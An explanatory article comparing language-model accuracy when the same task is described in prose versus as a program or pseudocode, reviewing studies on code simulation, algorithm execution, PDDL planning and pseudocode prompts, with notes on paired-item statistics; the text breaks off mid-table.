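# Prose or program: how the format of a task description changes the measured accuracy of language and multimodal models

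## What does it mean to give a model the same rule as prose and as a program?

People can describe a task to an AI model in different formats, such as ordinary sentences or a program with explicit steps, conditions and loops. Both formats can state the same rule, yet a model may answer correctly more often with one than with the other. Researchers measure the difference by giving a model the same tasks in both formats and comparing its scores. The comparison can help people decide how to write instructions for models and how to interpret published test scores, which may depend on the wording the testers chose.

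Most of the models in these comparisons are language models. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process to build an answer. The prompt is the text the model starts from, including the task and any instructions on how to reply. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text and answers in text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made such models the first focus of the blind-test program it launched in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

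A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems, called items, usually with known correct answers. Accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly. In its February 2026 *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation, NIST distinguishes between accuracy on the benchmark's items and expected accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a model solves 90 of 100 card puzzles, its accuracy on those puzzles is 90 percent, which is only an estimate of its accuracy on card puzzles in general.

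Testers make many choices before they arrive at a score. These include how to format prompts, which items to use and how to score the responses, according to *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance from nine countries and the European Union.

### A worked example

Here is a small rule as a prose description:

> Start with a total of 7. Take the cards 4, 3 and 6 in that order. If the number on a card is even, add it to the total. If it is odd, subtract 1 from the total. What is the total after the last card?

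And here is the same rule as a program description, in the programming language Python:

```python
total = 7
for card in [4, 3, 6]:
    if card % 2 == 0:
        total = total + card
    else:
        total = total - 1
print(total)
```

The expression `card % 2` gives the remainder after dividing the card's number by 2, so the condition holds for even cards. The first card, 4, is even and raises the total to 11. The 3 is odd and lowers it to 10. The 6 is even and raises it to 16, the answer. Many experiments write the program description in pseudocode, which sets out steps, conditions and loops as real code does but need not run on a computer.

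A looser version of the prose is ambiguous: "Start with a total of 7. For each card, add its number to the total if it is even, otherwise subtract 1." Most people will take "it" to mean the number on the card, but the grammar also allows it to mean the running total. On that second reading, the total of 7 is odd, so it falls to 6. Since 6 is even, the second card adds 3 and makes 9. Since 9 is odd, the total falls to 8, which is the answer. In Python the two readings differ by a single word, `card % 2` in one and `total % 2` in the other, so it is clear which number is being tested.

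Donald Knuth's textbook *The Art of Computer Programming*, excerpted by InformIT, calls the missing quality "definiteness", which means that each step of an algorithm must specify what to do in every case. Knuth concedes that his own algorithms, written in English, may fall short, and gives that as the reason for programming languages, "in which every statement has a very definite meaning". His example of an indefinite instruction is a recipe's "Add a dash of salt", which is good enough for a cook but leaves open whether the salt goes on top or on the side.

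If a tester compared the loose sentence with the Python program, a model that answered 8 to the sentence would be marked wrong for a reading that the sentence permits. The program would then look like the better format because of one ambiguous pronoun, which the tester could fix by rewording the sentence.

### When two versions are equivalent

Two descriptions are equivalent versions if they give the same correct answer for every input and carry the same information.

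The prose and the program must agree on every input, and a test on one input can miss a difference. If the total starts at 8 and the only cards are 4 and 6, both readings of the loose sentence give 18, so a tester who checked only that puzzle would find nothing wrong with the wording. Software engineers call two pieces of code functionally equivalent when they have the same input-output behavior, but for some tasks this is hard to settle. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) describes programming problems that admit more than one valid output, so two correct solutions can disagree. In the card game, "Name an even card" has two right answers, 4 and 6, while a program that returns the first even card gives only one. A tester would have to write "name the first even card" to make the prose match.

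The prose and the program must also give the model the same information. La Malfa and colleagues built pairs of tasks, one in words and one in Python. In one pair, the prose describes characters exchanging goods, and the code changes variables by the same amounts, almost line by line. In another, the prose asks for, say, the third-heaviest object in a group, while the program sorts a list of numbers by a particular method such as Bubble Sort. The answers can agree every time, but only the program supplies a method. Any difference in scores on that pair could come from the extra help, or from the extra work of following a slow method, as easily as from the format.

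Herbert Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978) calls two representations informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other without loss. The sentence "distance equals average velocity times time" and the matching formula pass this test. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can be seen in two ways, fails it when paired with a description that fixes which face is in front. The drawing can be constructed from the description, but the description can't be recovered from the drawing because the drawing doesn't show which face is in front. The loose card sentence fails for the same reason.

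Two representations can contain the same information without being equally easy to use. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, called two representations computationally equivalent only if any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other. Whether this holds depends on the person or system using them. One of their examples is Serbian and Croatian, which they treated as nearly the same spoken language in two alphabets. A reader used to one alphabet struggles with a newspaper in the other, although the words are much the same. Similarly, when a model scores differently on two versions of a task that contain the same information, the versions are not computationally equivalent for that model. There is no reason to expect the difference in scores to be the same for every model, and two models can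 even change places in a ranking when the format changes.

### Programs that list steps and notations that state facts

A program here means procedural notation, which lists steps to carry out. The other broad kind of formal notation is declarative, which states facts or constraints that the answer must satisfy but doesn't specify how to find it.

The textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, in the Source Academy edition, explains the distinction with square roots. The square root of x is the number y such that y is not negative and y² equals x. This definition is exact and is enough to check a proposed answer, but it gives almost no help in finding one. Rewriting it in JavaScript-like syntax, with brackets and a `return`, does not help either, because it still contains no method. A procedure for finding the square root starts from a guess and repeatedly averages the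 guess with x divided by the guess. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142.

The card rule also has a declarative form, in which the final total equals 7, plus the sum of the even cards, minus the number of odd cards. That is 7 + 10 − 1, or 16 again. This form is as precise as the Python program but has no loop, order or running total. Logical formulas and the constraints that engineers write for solver software are also declarative. The same textbook notes that programming languages generally require step-by-step methods, which is why people tend to treat "formal" and "procedural" as the same thing.

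Prose can also be procedural or declarative. The quoted card description lists steps, while "the total is 7 plus the even cards minus the count of odd ones" states a fact. A tester who compares declarative prose with a procedural program therefore changes both the language and the kind of content. To isolate the effect of format, the tester has to write the prose as steps too.

### The description, the working and the execution

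A model can receive a task description in one format and reason in the other. Given the card rule in Python, it may work through the rule in English ("4 is even, so the total is 11"), and given the rule in English, it may write a Python program first. The intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, whether in words or in code, are its reasoning trace.

The model can then work through the steps itself and state the result, which is model execution, or outside software can run the program and return the result, which is interpreter execution. The table shows how these choices combine for the card rule.

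| What the model receives | What the model writes before the answer | What carries out the steps |
|---|---|---|
| The rule in prose | Working in words | The model |
| The rule as a program | Working in words | The model |
| The rule in prose | A program and a simulated run of it | The model |
| The rule in prose | A program | A Python interpreter |

Only the top two rows differ in the description alone. La Malfa and colleagues made this kind of comparison by posing the question in words or in Python. They gave the models no interpreter and used one only to produce the correct answers for grading. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, kept the problem statement fixed and varied what came after it. Their models either reasoned in words or wrote a program and simulated it. Python then ran the same program, so the simulated run and the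 real run differed only in the executor. Although both studies compare code with language, they vary different things, so the results of one can't substitute for those of the other.

The choice of executor also changes which mistakes are possible. An interpreter does not make arithmetic slips, but it runs whatever program it receives. If a model translates the loose card sentence into a test on `total`, Python will return 8 every time. Edsger Dijkstra, in his essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, recalled that since the early days of computing people had blamed the machine for following instructions strictly, even when they contained an obvious mistake. A language model that executes the program itself may skip a line of a correct program, or read a faulty one as its author meant it. If the model receives a complete program and can use an interpreter, it has little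 to do except pass the code along, so a high score would be little evidence of how well it follows the rule.

A tester may ask for the final answer as a bare number, a full sentence or JSON (a structured text format that software can read easily). This choice is separate from the format of the task description, which is the subject here, but it should be the same for both descriptions. So should answer extraction, the step that finds the final answer in the response before grading. Tong and colleagues required JSON throughout, and the International Network advises testers always to use the same scoring criteria and graders for outputs they want to compare.

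### The format gap and why the items should be paired

The quantity of interest is the format gap:

**format gap = accuracy with the program description − accuracy with the prose description**

The format gap is a model's accuracy with programs minus its accuracy with prose, so a positive gap means that the model did better with programs. In an invented example, a model that solves 70 of 100 card puzzles written as programs and 64 written as prose has a format gap of +6 percentage points.

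The subtraction is fair only if the puzzles are the same. If the programs dealt three cards each and the prose versions dealt thirty, the gap would mostly reflect puzzle length. Paired items avoid this problem because each puzzle appears once in each format, with the same starting total and the same cards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) stresses that such pairing is a property of the experiment, which the tester has to build in from the start.

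Pairing also makes the measurement more precise. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Subtracting a puzzle's prose score from its program score gives +1, 0 or −1, and the average over all puzzles is the format gap. Suppose the model solved 60 of the 100 puzzles in both formats, failed 26 in both, solved 10 only as programs and 4 only as prose. The gap of +6 percentage points comes entirely from the last 14 puzzles, because the other 86 contribute nothing, however easy or hard they were.

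In symbols, with p for the program scores, w for the prose scores and N for the number of puzzles:

variance of the average difference = [Var(p) + Var(w) − 2 Cov(p, w)] / N

When the same puzzles tend to be easy in both formats, the covariance, Cov(p, w), is positive and reduces the uncertainty in the gap. In the invented example, the standard error, which is how much the gap would typically vary from one sample of puzzles to another, is about 3.7 points. It would be about 6.6 points if the same two accuracies came from two unrelated sets of 100 puzzles. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no additional questions, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison as a general practice. Both papers discuss comparisons between two models, but the algebra is the same for one model and two formats.

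Testers should keep the results for each puzzle as well as the average, because different patterns can produce the same gap. A model could solve 70 puzzles as programs and 64 as prose by solving 6 only as programs and none only as prose. It could also get those scores by solving 36 only as programs and 30 only as prose. Statistical tests on paired items use these counts. In the second case, the formats may suit different puzzles, or the model may give different answers from one attempt to the next. The tester has to run each puzzle several times in each format to find out which.

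## Does a model carry out a procedure better from prose or from a program?

Researchers test this by writing every step of a procedure both in prose and as a program, then having a model carry out each version without an interpreter. The model doesn't have to invent a method, so a wrong answer usually comes from misreading a step, skipping one or making an arithmetic mistake.

### Stories and code with the same steps

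La Malfa and colleagues came closest to this design. Their pairs of tasks in words and in Python cover five kinds of problem.

| Everyday version | Python version | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Characters exchange goods; how many does one of them have at the end? | Additions, subtractions and assignments | 10 to 50 exchanges or lines |
| The same, but only some exchanges affect the answer | Only some lines affect the answer | 10 to 50 exchanges or lines |
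| The same, but the answer covers several characters | The answer covers several variables | 10 to 50 exchanges or lines |
| Repeated sums, such as an apple bought every working day for two months | Loops inside loops | More levels of repetition |
| Which object in a group is, say, the third-heaviest? | A sorting algorithm applied to a list | More objects |

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, all released in 2023 or 2024. They ran each task three times with 30 programs per run and asked the models to reason step by step before answering.

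Here is an invented pair in the style of the goods exchange. In Python, `-=` subtracts from a variable and `+=` adds to it.

| Story | Code |
|---|---|
| Ada has 6 apples, Ben has 2 and Cleo has none. | `ada = 6; ben = 2; cleo = 0` |
| Ada gives Ben 4 apples. | `ada -= 4; ben += 4` |
| Ben gives Cleo all his apples. | `cleo += ben; ben = 0` |
| Cleo gives Ada 1 apple. | `cleo -= 1; ada += 1` |
| How many apples does Ada have? | `print(ada)` |

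Ada has 6 apples, then 2, then 3. Ben's gift to Cleo doesn't change Ada's total, so a model could skip that line and still answer correctly. The second pair of tasks tests whether models can tell which lines affect the answer.

In the goods exchange, a model's scores on the stories and on the code rose and fell together as the number of exchanges changed. La Malfa and colleagues concluded that code, which is easy to generate, can stand in for handwritten stories in many tests. But scores on the two formats can be strongly correlated and still differ by a large amount. If a model scored 90, 70 and 50 percent on code of increasing length and 80, 60 and 40 percent on the matching stories, the correlation would be perfect and the gap would be 10 points at every length.

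The direction of the gap differed among three OpenAI models. GPT-4 did better on the stories and GPT-4o did better on the code, mostly on the longer problems. An earlier version of the work, *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2024), found that the older GPT-3.5-Turbo also did better on the code.

Which format worked better also depended on the task. When only some of the exchanges mattered, Llama-3.1-405B always did better on code than on prose. GPT-4o did well on short programs of this kind, but its accuracy fell to zero as they grew longer, so code no longer had an advantage at that length. On repeated sums, models scored lower on the everyday version than on nested loops. On sorting, the code version unexpectedly became easier for GPT-4 and GPT-4o as the lists grew longer.

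La Malfa and colleagues published these paired scores as curves, so it is easier to see which format scored higher than by how much. Three runs of 30 give 90 answers at each length. At 50 percent accuracy, the standard error for each format is about 5 points, so a small gap between formats at a single length could easily be chance.

The researchers also examined GPT-4o's wrong answers. On the stories, it often updated only one side of an exchange, merged consecutive purchases or failed to account for a character having nothing left after giving everything away. Such errors can happen because a story leaves slightly more for the model to work out. In the apple example, "Ada gives Ben 4 apples" is one sentence but requires two updates, and the code writes out both. On the code, GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as dropping a minus sign, abandoning the working partway through or using a variable's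 old value after the program had reset it to zero.

In a sixth comparison, the researchers translated an existing object-tracking test into Python, and Llama-3.1-405B also did much better on the code version. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored very well in both formats. But a related OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, could complete cut-off items from the original test almost word for word, which strongly suggests that the test was in its training data. If GPT-4 and GPT-4o had seen the test too, their prose scores may partly reflect memory, and their results are weak evidence about the effect of format.

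### Models that recognize the algorithm

A model can give the right output for a program without following it. La Malfa and colleagues found signs of this when they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B the code for eight sorting algorithms, each in two versions, with lists of 10 to 40 numbers to sort.

If a model were carrying out the steps, longer lists and slower algorithms should have produced more errors, but both relationships were weak. How well known the algorithm was mattered more. The models often got the right result for standard algorithms such as Insertion Sort, but with less common ones they could write out the expected steps and still fail on short lists. GPT-3.5-Turbo was accurate on lists of 40 numbers, though it wrote much less working for them than for shorter lists. It had apparently stopped simulating the program and just written the numbers in order, which the researchers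 call "lazy execution". GPT-4 kept writing out the steps on long lists.

In one failure, a list contained the number 58 four times, but the model's sorted answer contained it only three times. Bubble Sort only swaps neighboring numbers, so it can't lose one. The model may have written a plausible sorted list instead of running the program swap by swap, although a copying error would look the same.

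The researchers then tested the effect of familiarity more directly by making small changes to five well-known algorithms. They hid the function names and kept the length of the code about the same. One original function adds the whole numbers below n, which gives 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 when n is 5. The altered version adds the even numbers and subtracts the odd ones, which gives 0 − 1 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 2. Another change made Bubble Sort put the largest number first. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B were accurate on the originals and much less accurate on the altered versions. Telling the models to simulate the program line by line helped only slightly.

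*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) reports a similar weakness in later models. The researchers gave each model formal rules for how a programming language behaves and asked which rule applied at each step. When they altered the rules, few frontier models kept their accuracy. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, modestly and in one setting.

Recognition can therefore distort the measured difference between prose and program. If the program is a famous algorithm and the prose describes an unfamiliar situation, a model may score higher on the program only because it recognized the algorithm. The sorting pair has this problem, and recognition may also explain why GPT-4 and GPT-4o did better on longer lists. A fairer test would use the same altered or invented procedure in both formats.

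### Textbook algorithms in English and in Python

In a different test, models were far more accurate with prose than with code. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, took 26 algorithms from a standard textbook and wrote each as numbered English steps. For comparison, they replaced the steps with Python code and kept the input the same. They tested each algorithm on 10 random inputs, and the models had no interpreter.

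| Model | English steps (%) | Python (%) | Format gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 65.4 | −34.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.0 | 27.3 | −7.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 36.2 | 25.4 | −10.8 |

GPT-4 made no mistakes when the procedures were described in English. When they were written in Python, it failed every input for two of the graph algorithms but still solved every input for simpler procedures such as binary search. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Python is harder because the model first has to interpret the code, such as by working out which line comes next.

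But the two versions differed in more than format. The English steps specified which values to print, included questions along the way and replaced some variables with their actual values. For the bracket-matching task, they also listed which brackets pair together. The Python code had none of this guidance. Adding comments to the code that specified the same values to print might have removed much of the difference, so the 34.6 points combine the effect of detailed guidance with any effect of English.

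Some individual results also run opposite to the averages. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved all 10 Bubble Sort inputs from Python and 6 from English, and it did better from Python on Insertion Sort and Quicksort too. The researchers checked the intermediate lists for Bubble Sort, and GPT-3.5-Turbo got every one right when it worked from Python, which suggests that it carried out the steps rather than recognizing the algorithm and going straight to the sorted list. These lists had at most 10 numbers, and the same model may well skip the steps on a list of 40.

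### How much detail the pseudocode contains

A program description can spell out every operation or give only the main stages. *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of detail on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. The model received a problem in words and one input, and had to predict a correct program's output. It wrote pseudocode for the problem, then executed that pseudocode itself. Unlike the previous tests, this one didn't supply the procedure, so a wrong answer could come from bad pseudocode or bad execution.

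The researchers used the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and took a majority vote over 10 attempts. They also compared having the model execute the pseudocode step by step with having it do so in a condensed three-step form.

| Pseudocode | Executed step by step (%) | Executed in three steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level (closest to code) | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Middle | 34.4 | 32.5 |
| High-level (most abstract) | 25.1 | 35.0 |

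High-level pseudocode had both the best score and the worst, so the results don't support Han and colleagues' conclusion that the more abstract forms consistently beat the low-level one. With step-by-step execution, high-level pseudocode scored 6 points below the low-level version. An outline may leave out steps that the model has to trace, but the experiment doesn't test this. The other differences are only a few points, so the table gives little reason to favor one level of detail without considering how the model will use it.

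A stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version), gained nothing from writing pseudocode or code when it had to execute the program itself. It scored 74.2 percent when it predicted the output from the problem's description in words alone, 74.1 percent when it executed its own pseudocode, and 72.2 percent when it executed its own code.

### Planning problems in English and in PDDL

The longest series of comparisons between English and a formal language comes from planning. A planning problem gives a starting situation, a goal and the available actions, and a solution is a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In Blocksworld, a standard example, a robot hand moves blocks until they form the required stacks. One of its actions looks roughly like this in PDDL:

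```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (clear ?b) (on-table ?b) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (clear ?b))
               (not (on-table ?b)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

The rule in English is that the hand can pick up a block if the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it, and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand is holding the block, so none of the three conditions is true any more.

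PDDL looks like code but is declarative, so the model has to find the sequence of actions itself. A gap in accuracy between English and PDDL descriptions is therefore evidence about formal notation in general, and only indirect evidence about programs with ordered steps.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same problems in both languages, with one solved example in the prompt or none. Besides Blocksworld, they used Logistics, in which trucks and airplanes deliver packages. A program checked whether each plan worked.

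| Model and task | Examples | Solved in English | Solved in PDDL | PDDL minus English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 1 | 206 of 600 | 75 of 600 | −21.8 |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 0 | 210 of 600 | 106 of 600 | −17.3 |
| GPT-4, Logistics | 1 | 28 of 200 | 28 of 200 | 0 |
| GPT-4, Logistics | 0 | 15 of 200 | 11 of 200 | −2.0 |
| GPT-3.5, Blocksworld | 1 | 37 of 600 | 12 of 600 | −4.2 |
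| GPT-3.5, Blocksworld | 0 | 8 of 600 | 12 of 600 | +0.7 |

GPT-4 did much better with English prompts than with PDDL prompts on Blocksworld, but not on Logistics. A model given a PDDL prompt also had to write its plan in PDDL, so some of the gap may come from trouble writing PDDL rather than reading it.

The group, which includes Subbarao Kambhampati, considered English the better format for ordinary language models. According to the follow-up *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), it had therefore been reporting the English scores to be fair to the models.

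That choice would have been wrong for at least one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) found that it did much better on the Blocksworld problems of Valmeekam and colleagues in PDDL than in prose. On their own Blocksworld set, the result depended on the number of blocks and examples.

| Gemini 1.5 Pro, English / PDDL (%) | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks |
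|---|---|---|---|
| Valmeekam's problems, 1 example | 30.0 / 60.0 | 18.4 / 36.4 | 14.2 / 23.6 |
| Bohnet's problems, 1 example | 66.0 / 100 | 38.5 / 44.6 | 32.4 / 32.0 |
| Bohnet's problems, 2 examples | 66.0 / 100 | 58.5 / 44.6 | 53.9 / 50.9 |

English led by about 14 points with two examples and four blocks, but PDDL led by 6 with one example. For the first row, Bohnet and colleagues used the English prompts from the earlier study and found that GPT-4 did better with them than Gemini did. Gemini's results improved when the prompt asked for a plan "as plain text without formatting" instead of introducing it with "My plan is as follows". Changing one line of the prompt could therefore explain part of PDDL's apparent advantage.

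### Newer models

Better models have since made the original Blocksworld problems nearly useless for comparing formats. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 97.8 percent of a 600-problem Blocksworld set, so a change of format could add at most 2.2 points.

Harder problems leave more room for scores to differ. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks, and later added models from 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, the best conventional planning program they tested solved 234, and GPT-5 solved 205. All the problems were in PDDL, so there is no English score to compare with these results.

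Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name in the PDDL, such as `drive` or `truck`, with a random string. The logic of the problems stayed the same, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 245 solved problems to 231, GPT-5 from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. Models evidently use the ordinary meaning of the words inside a formal description. This matters for comparisons of format because a tester who turns a story about Ada's apples into operations on `a0` and `a1` removes those meanings as well as the sentences. Some of La Malfa and colleagues' code has variable names like these. Keeping the names, as in the apple example above, avoids the problem.

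Long procedures also remain difficult for recent open models. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, a list of arithmetic steps and two starting numbers. Average accuracy fell from 63 percent with 5 steps to 20 percent with 95. It fell further when a step used results from several steps earlier instead of only the latest ones. Besides making arithmetic errors, the models often skipped steps, and the share of responses with any readable answer dropped by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures.

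Panda and colleagues call their descriptions natural language, but the example they print has a function header and lines such as "S3 = S1 + S2", so it is closer to pseudocode. They used only this format and tested no commercial frontier models. Their results show that open models still make enough execution errors for a difference in accuracy between prose and programs to appear, but not which format would be more accurate.

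### Whether the results share a direction

Neither prose nor code was consistently better. GPT-4's results come closest to a pattern. It did better from prose in the goods exchange, on the textbook algorithms and on Blocksworld, but it did better from code on nested loops, and the two formats tied on Logistics with one example. Llama-3.1-405B mostly did better from code. Within a single set of problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes did better from prose and sometimes from code.

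The largest gaps are also the hardest to attribute to format. The English steps that gave GPT-4 its lead of 34.6 points contained extra guidance, and the 30-point lead for PDDL on three-block problems came with prompts from two research groups. The goods exchange is a cleaner comparison because its two versions match almost line by line. On that task, GPT-4 did better with prose and GPT-4o did better with code.

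## Does rewriting instructions as pseudocode raise accuracy?

Many instructions contain no algorithm. "Decide whether this review is positive" requires a judgment, and writing it as a function doesn't supply a method for making one. A tester can still put it in program form, with named inputs, conditions and return values. People also convert workplace procedures for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with many steps, such as booking a flight. In nearly all the experiments here, the model reads the converted text and answers or acts itself, without passing it to an interpreter.

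### One instruction in two formats

Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions*, rewrote the instructions for 132 language tasks by hand. Here is an invented instruction, followed by a conversion in their style:

> Read a customer's review of a hotel. Answer "positive" if the customer enjoyed the stay and "negative" if not.

```python
def rate_stay(review: str) -> str:
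    """Decide whether the customer enjoyed the stay.

Parameters:
        review (str): the customer's review
    Returns:
        str: "positive" or "negative"
    """
    # judge the customer's opinion of the hotel
    if customer_enjoyed_stay(review):
        return "positive"
    return "negative"

>>> rate_stay("The bed was soft and the staff were kind.")
```

A computer can't run this because the program never defines `customer_enjoyed_stay`. The model has to judge for itself whether the customer enjoyed the stay, then write its answer after the last line, where Python would print the result. The text in triple quotation marks is a docstring, ordinary prose that documents a function.

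Mishra and colleagues added no steps to the original instructions, but their pseudocode version states the task twice, once in the docstring and once in the code, and labels the input and output. Repetition and labels might help a model just as much in prose.

Some notations fall between prose and pseudocode. *PromptMN* (Dovdon, 2026) proposes marking up ordinary sentences with short labels for goals, constraints, inputs and outputs. It reports that models followed conditions and repeated steps in this notation without extra training, but that doesn't show that they perform better with it than with prose.

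### Short instructions and questions

Mishra and colleagues tested two sizes each of CodeGen, which had extra training on Python, and BLOOM, which was trained on both human and programming languages. None of these models had been trained to follow instructions. Each of the 132 tasks had 1,000 items, and the prompts contained no solved examples. The table shows the share of answers across all tasks that exactly matched the reference answer. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

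| Model | Prose (%) | Pseudocode (%) | Format gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2B | 14.7 | 20.2 | +5.5 |
| CodeGen 6B | 13.4 | 21.8 | +8.4 |
| BLOOM 3B | 13.2 | 16.5 | +3.3 |
| BLOOM 7B | 12.2 | 17.6 | +5.4 |

All four models did better with pseudocode. On classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or irony, their F1 scores rose by 7 to 16 points. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. But performance was still poor. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 36.2, and only CodeGen 6B with pseudocode beat that, with 37.5.

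Part of the gain from pseudocode probably came from getting the models to answer at all. A model without instruction training tends to continue a text instead of responding to it. In one test, Mishra and colleagues removed the instructions and left only two solved examples. CodeGen 6B scored 0.1 on classification when the examples were in prose and 21.5 when they were calls to a function named `func`. That name contains no information about the task, so the function call most likely helped by making a short answer the natural continuation. The higher score was also as high as the model's score with the full prose instruction and no examples.

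The researchers also checked how much the docstrings and comments contributed. They removed them from the pseudocode, and separately added them to the prose.

| Classification score (F1) | CodeGen 6B | BLOOM 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 21.5 | 20.3 |
| Prose with docstrings and comments | 25.4 | 23.3 |
| Pseudocode without docstrings and comments | 34.8 | 24.7 |
| Pseudocode with docstrings and comments | 37.5 | 28.5 |

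The extra text helped both formats, but it reduced pseudocode's lead from 16 points to 12 for CodeGen 6B and from 8 to 5 for BLOOM 7B. Repetition therefore explains less than half of the original gap.

Question answering was the exception, with the BLOOM models doing slightly better with prose, by about 1 point on a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. For many of these tasks, the body of the function was a single line that amounted to "get the answer from the passage", so the conversion clarified little. Multiple-choice questions have more detailed instructions, which must specify whether to return a letter, the text of an option or both. Pseudocode raised exact matches on these questions from 8.2 to 19.6 percent for CodeGen 6B and from 10.7 to 18.4 percent for BLOOM 7B.

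A comparison with larger models gave much less support to pseudocode. Zhang, Dugan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Curious Case of Code Prompts*, tested three OpenAI models on 12 tasks. The original `davinci` had no special training on code, `code-davinci-002` was trained on both text and code, and `text-davinci-002` was `code-davinci-002` with further training on human demonstrations. Most tasks had 1,000 test items, and each prompt included up to 4,000 tokens of solved examples.

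The table shows the format gap in points for seven of the tasks. The scores are accuracy except for HotpotQA and SQuAD, where they are F1. The HotpotQA prompts were too long for `davinci`.

| Task | `davinci` | `code-davinci-002` | `text-davinci-002` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put two steps in order (wikiHow temporal) | +3.7 | +10.5 | +7.3 |
| Decide what a sentence refers to (WinoGrande) | −1.3 | +10.9 | +9.8 |
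| Match a step to a goal (wikiHow goal-step) | −4.5 | −2.6 | −0.4 |
| Judge a film review (IMDb) | +6.3 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Decide whether one statement follows from another (ANLI) | +2.7 | −1.1 | +5.3 |
| Answer from several articles (HotpotQA) | – | −2.1 | −14.0 |
| Answer from one passage (SQuAD) | −1.6 | −2.5 | −1.4 |

Code prompts considerably improved the two newer models' scores on ordering steps and on WinoGrande. They lowered all three models' scores on both summarization tasks, and `code-davinci-002` did better with code on only 3 of the 12 tasks. The kind of task did not reliably predict whether code would help. The two wikiHow tasks both test common sense, but code raised `code-davinci-002`'s accuracy on one and lowered it on the other. On HellaSwag, another test of common sense, `code-davinci-002` did better with prose (65.2 against 60.6 percent), while `text-davinci-002` did better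 with code (77.3 against 71.7 percent).

These code prompts contained few steps or conditions. For the ordering task, the code stored a goal and two steps in variables and ended with an unfinished list for the model to complete. The prose version was a sentence that stopped where the first step should go. Only the code version included an explicit instruction to predict the correct order, and it asked for both steps instead of just the first. The two prompts therefore differed in more than format, although the solved examples would have made the task clear in either case.

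The style of the code mattered too. Zhang and colleagues wrote four code versions for each task, ranging from variables with generic names to a full Python class. On WinoGrande and step ordering, the best and worst styles were almost 14 points apart, more than the gap between code and prose on the same tasks. The main comparison slightly favored code because it used the code style with the best average rank across the 12 tasks, but only one prose prompt per task.

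The two studies may disagree because Zhang's models were given many solved examples and Mishra's were given none. Solved examples show what an answer should look like, so a format that also makes this clear would help Mishra's models more. But the models also differed in size and training, so the comparison can't show whether the examples caused the disagreement.

### Rules with conditions

Questions about rules seem better suited to code, since a rule such as "visitors may bring a dog if it is on a lead" translates directly into an `if` statement. Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024), in *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, had a model convert such questions and their source documents into code, with the original sentences kept as comments:

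```python
# Visitors may bring a dog if it is on a lead.
if dog_on_lead:
    dog_allowed = True
```

The same model then read the code and reasoned and answered in words. For comparison, it did the same with the original text. Both prompts included one solved example for each type of answer.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B on three datasets. ConditionalQA has questions about long documents, ShARC has questions about rules that come up in conversations, and BoardgameQA has puzzles with conflicting rules that take one, two or three steps of reasoning. The table gives F1 scores for prose, then for code.

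| Model | ConditionalQA | ShARC | BoardgameQA, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.7 / 60.6 | 63.0 / 55.0 | 51.2 / 58.7 | 37.4 / 55.6 | 27.8 / 50.3 |
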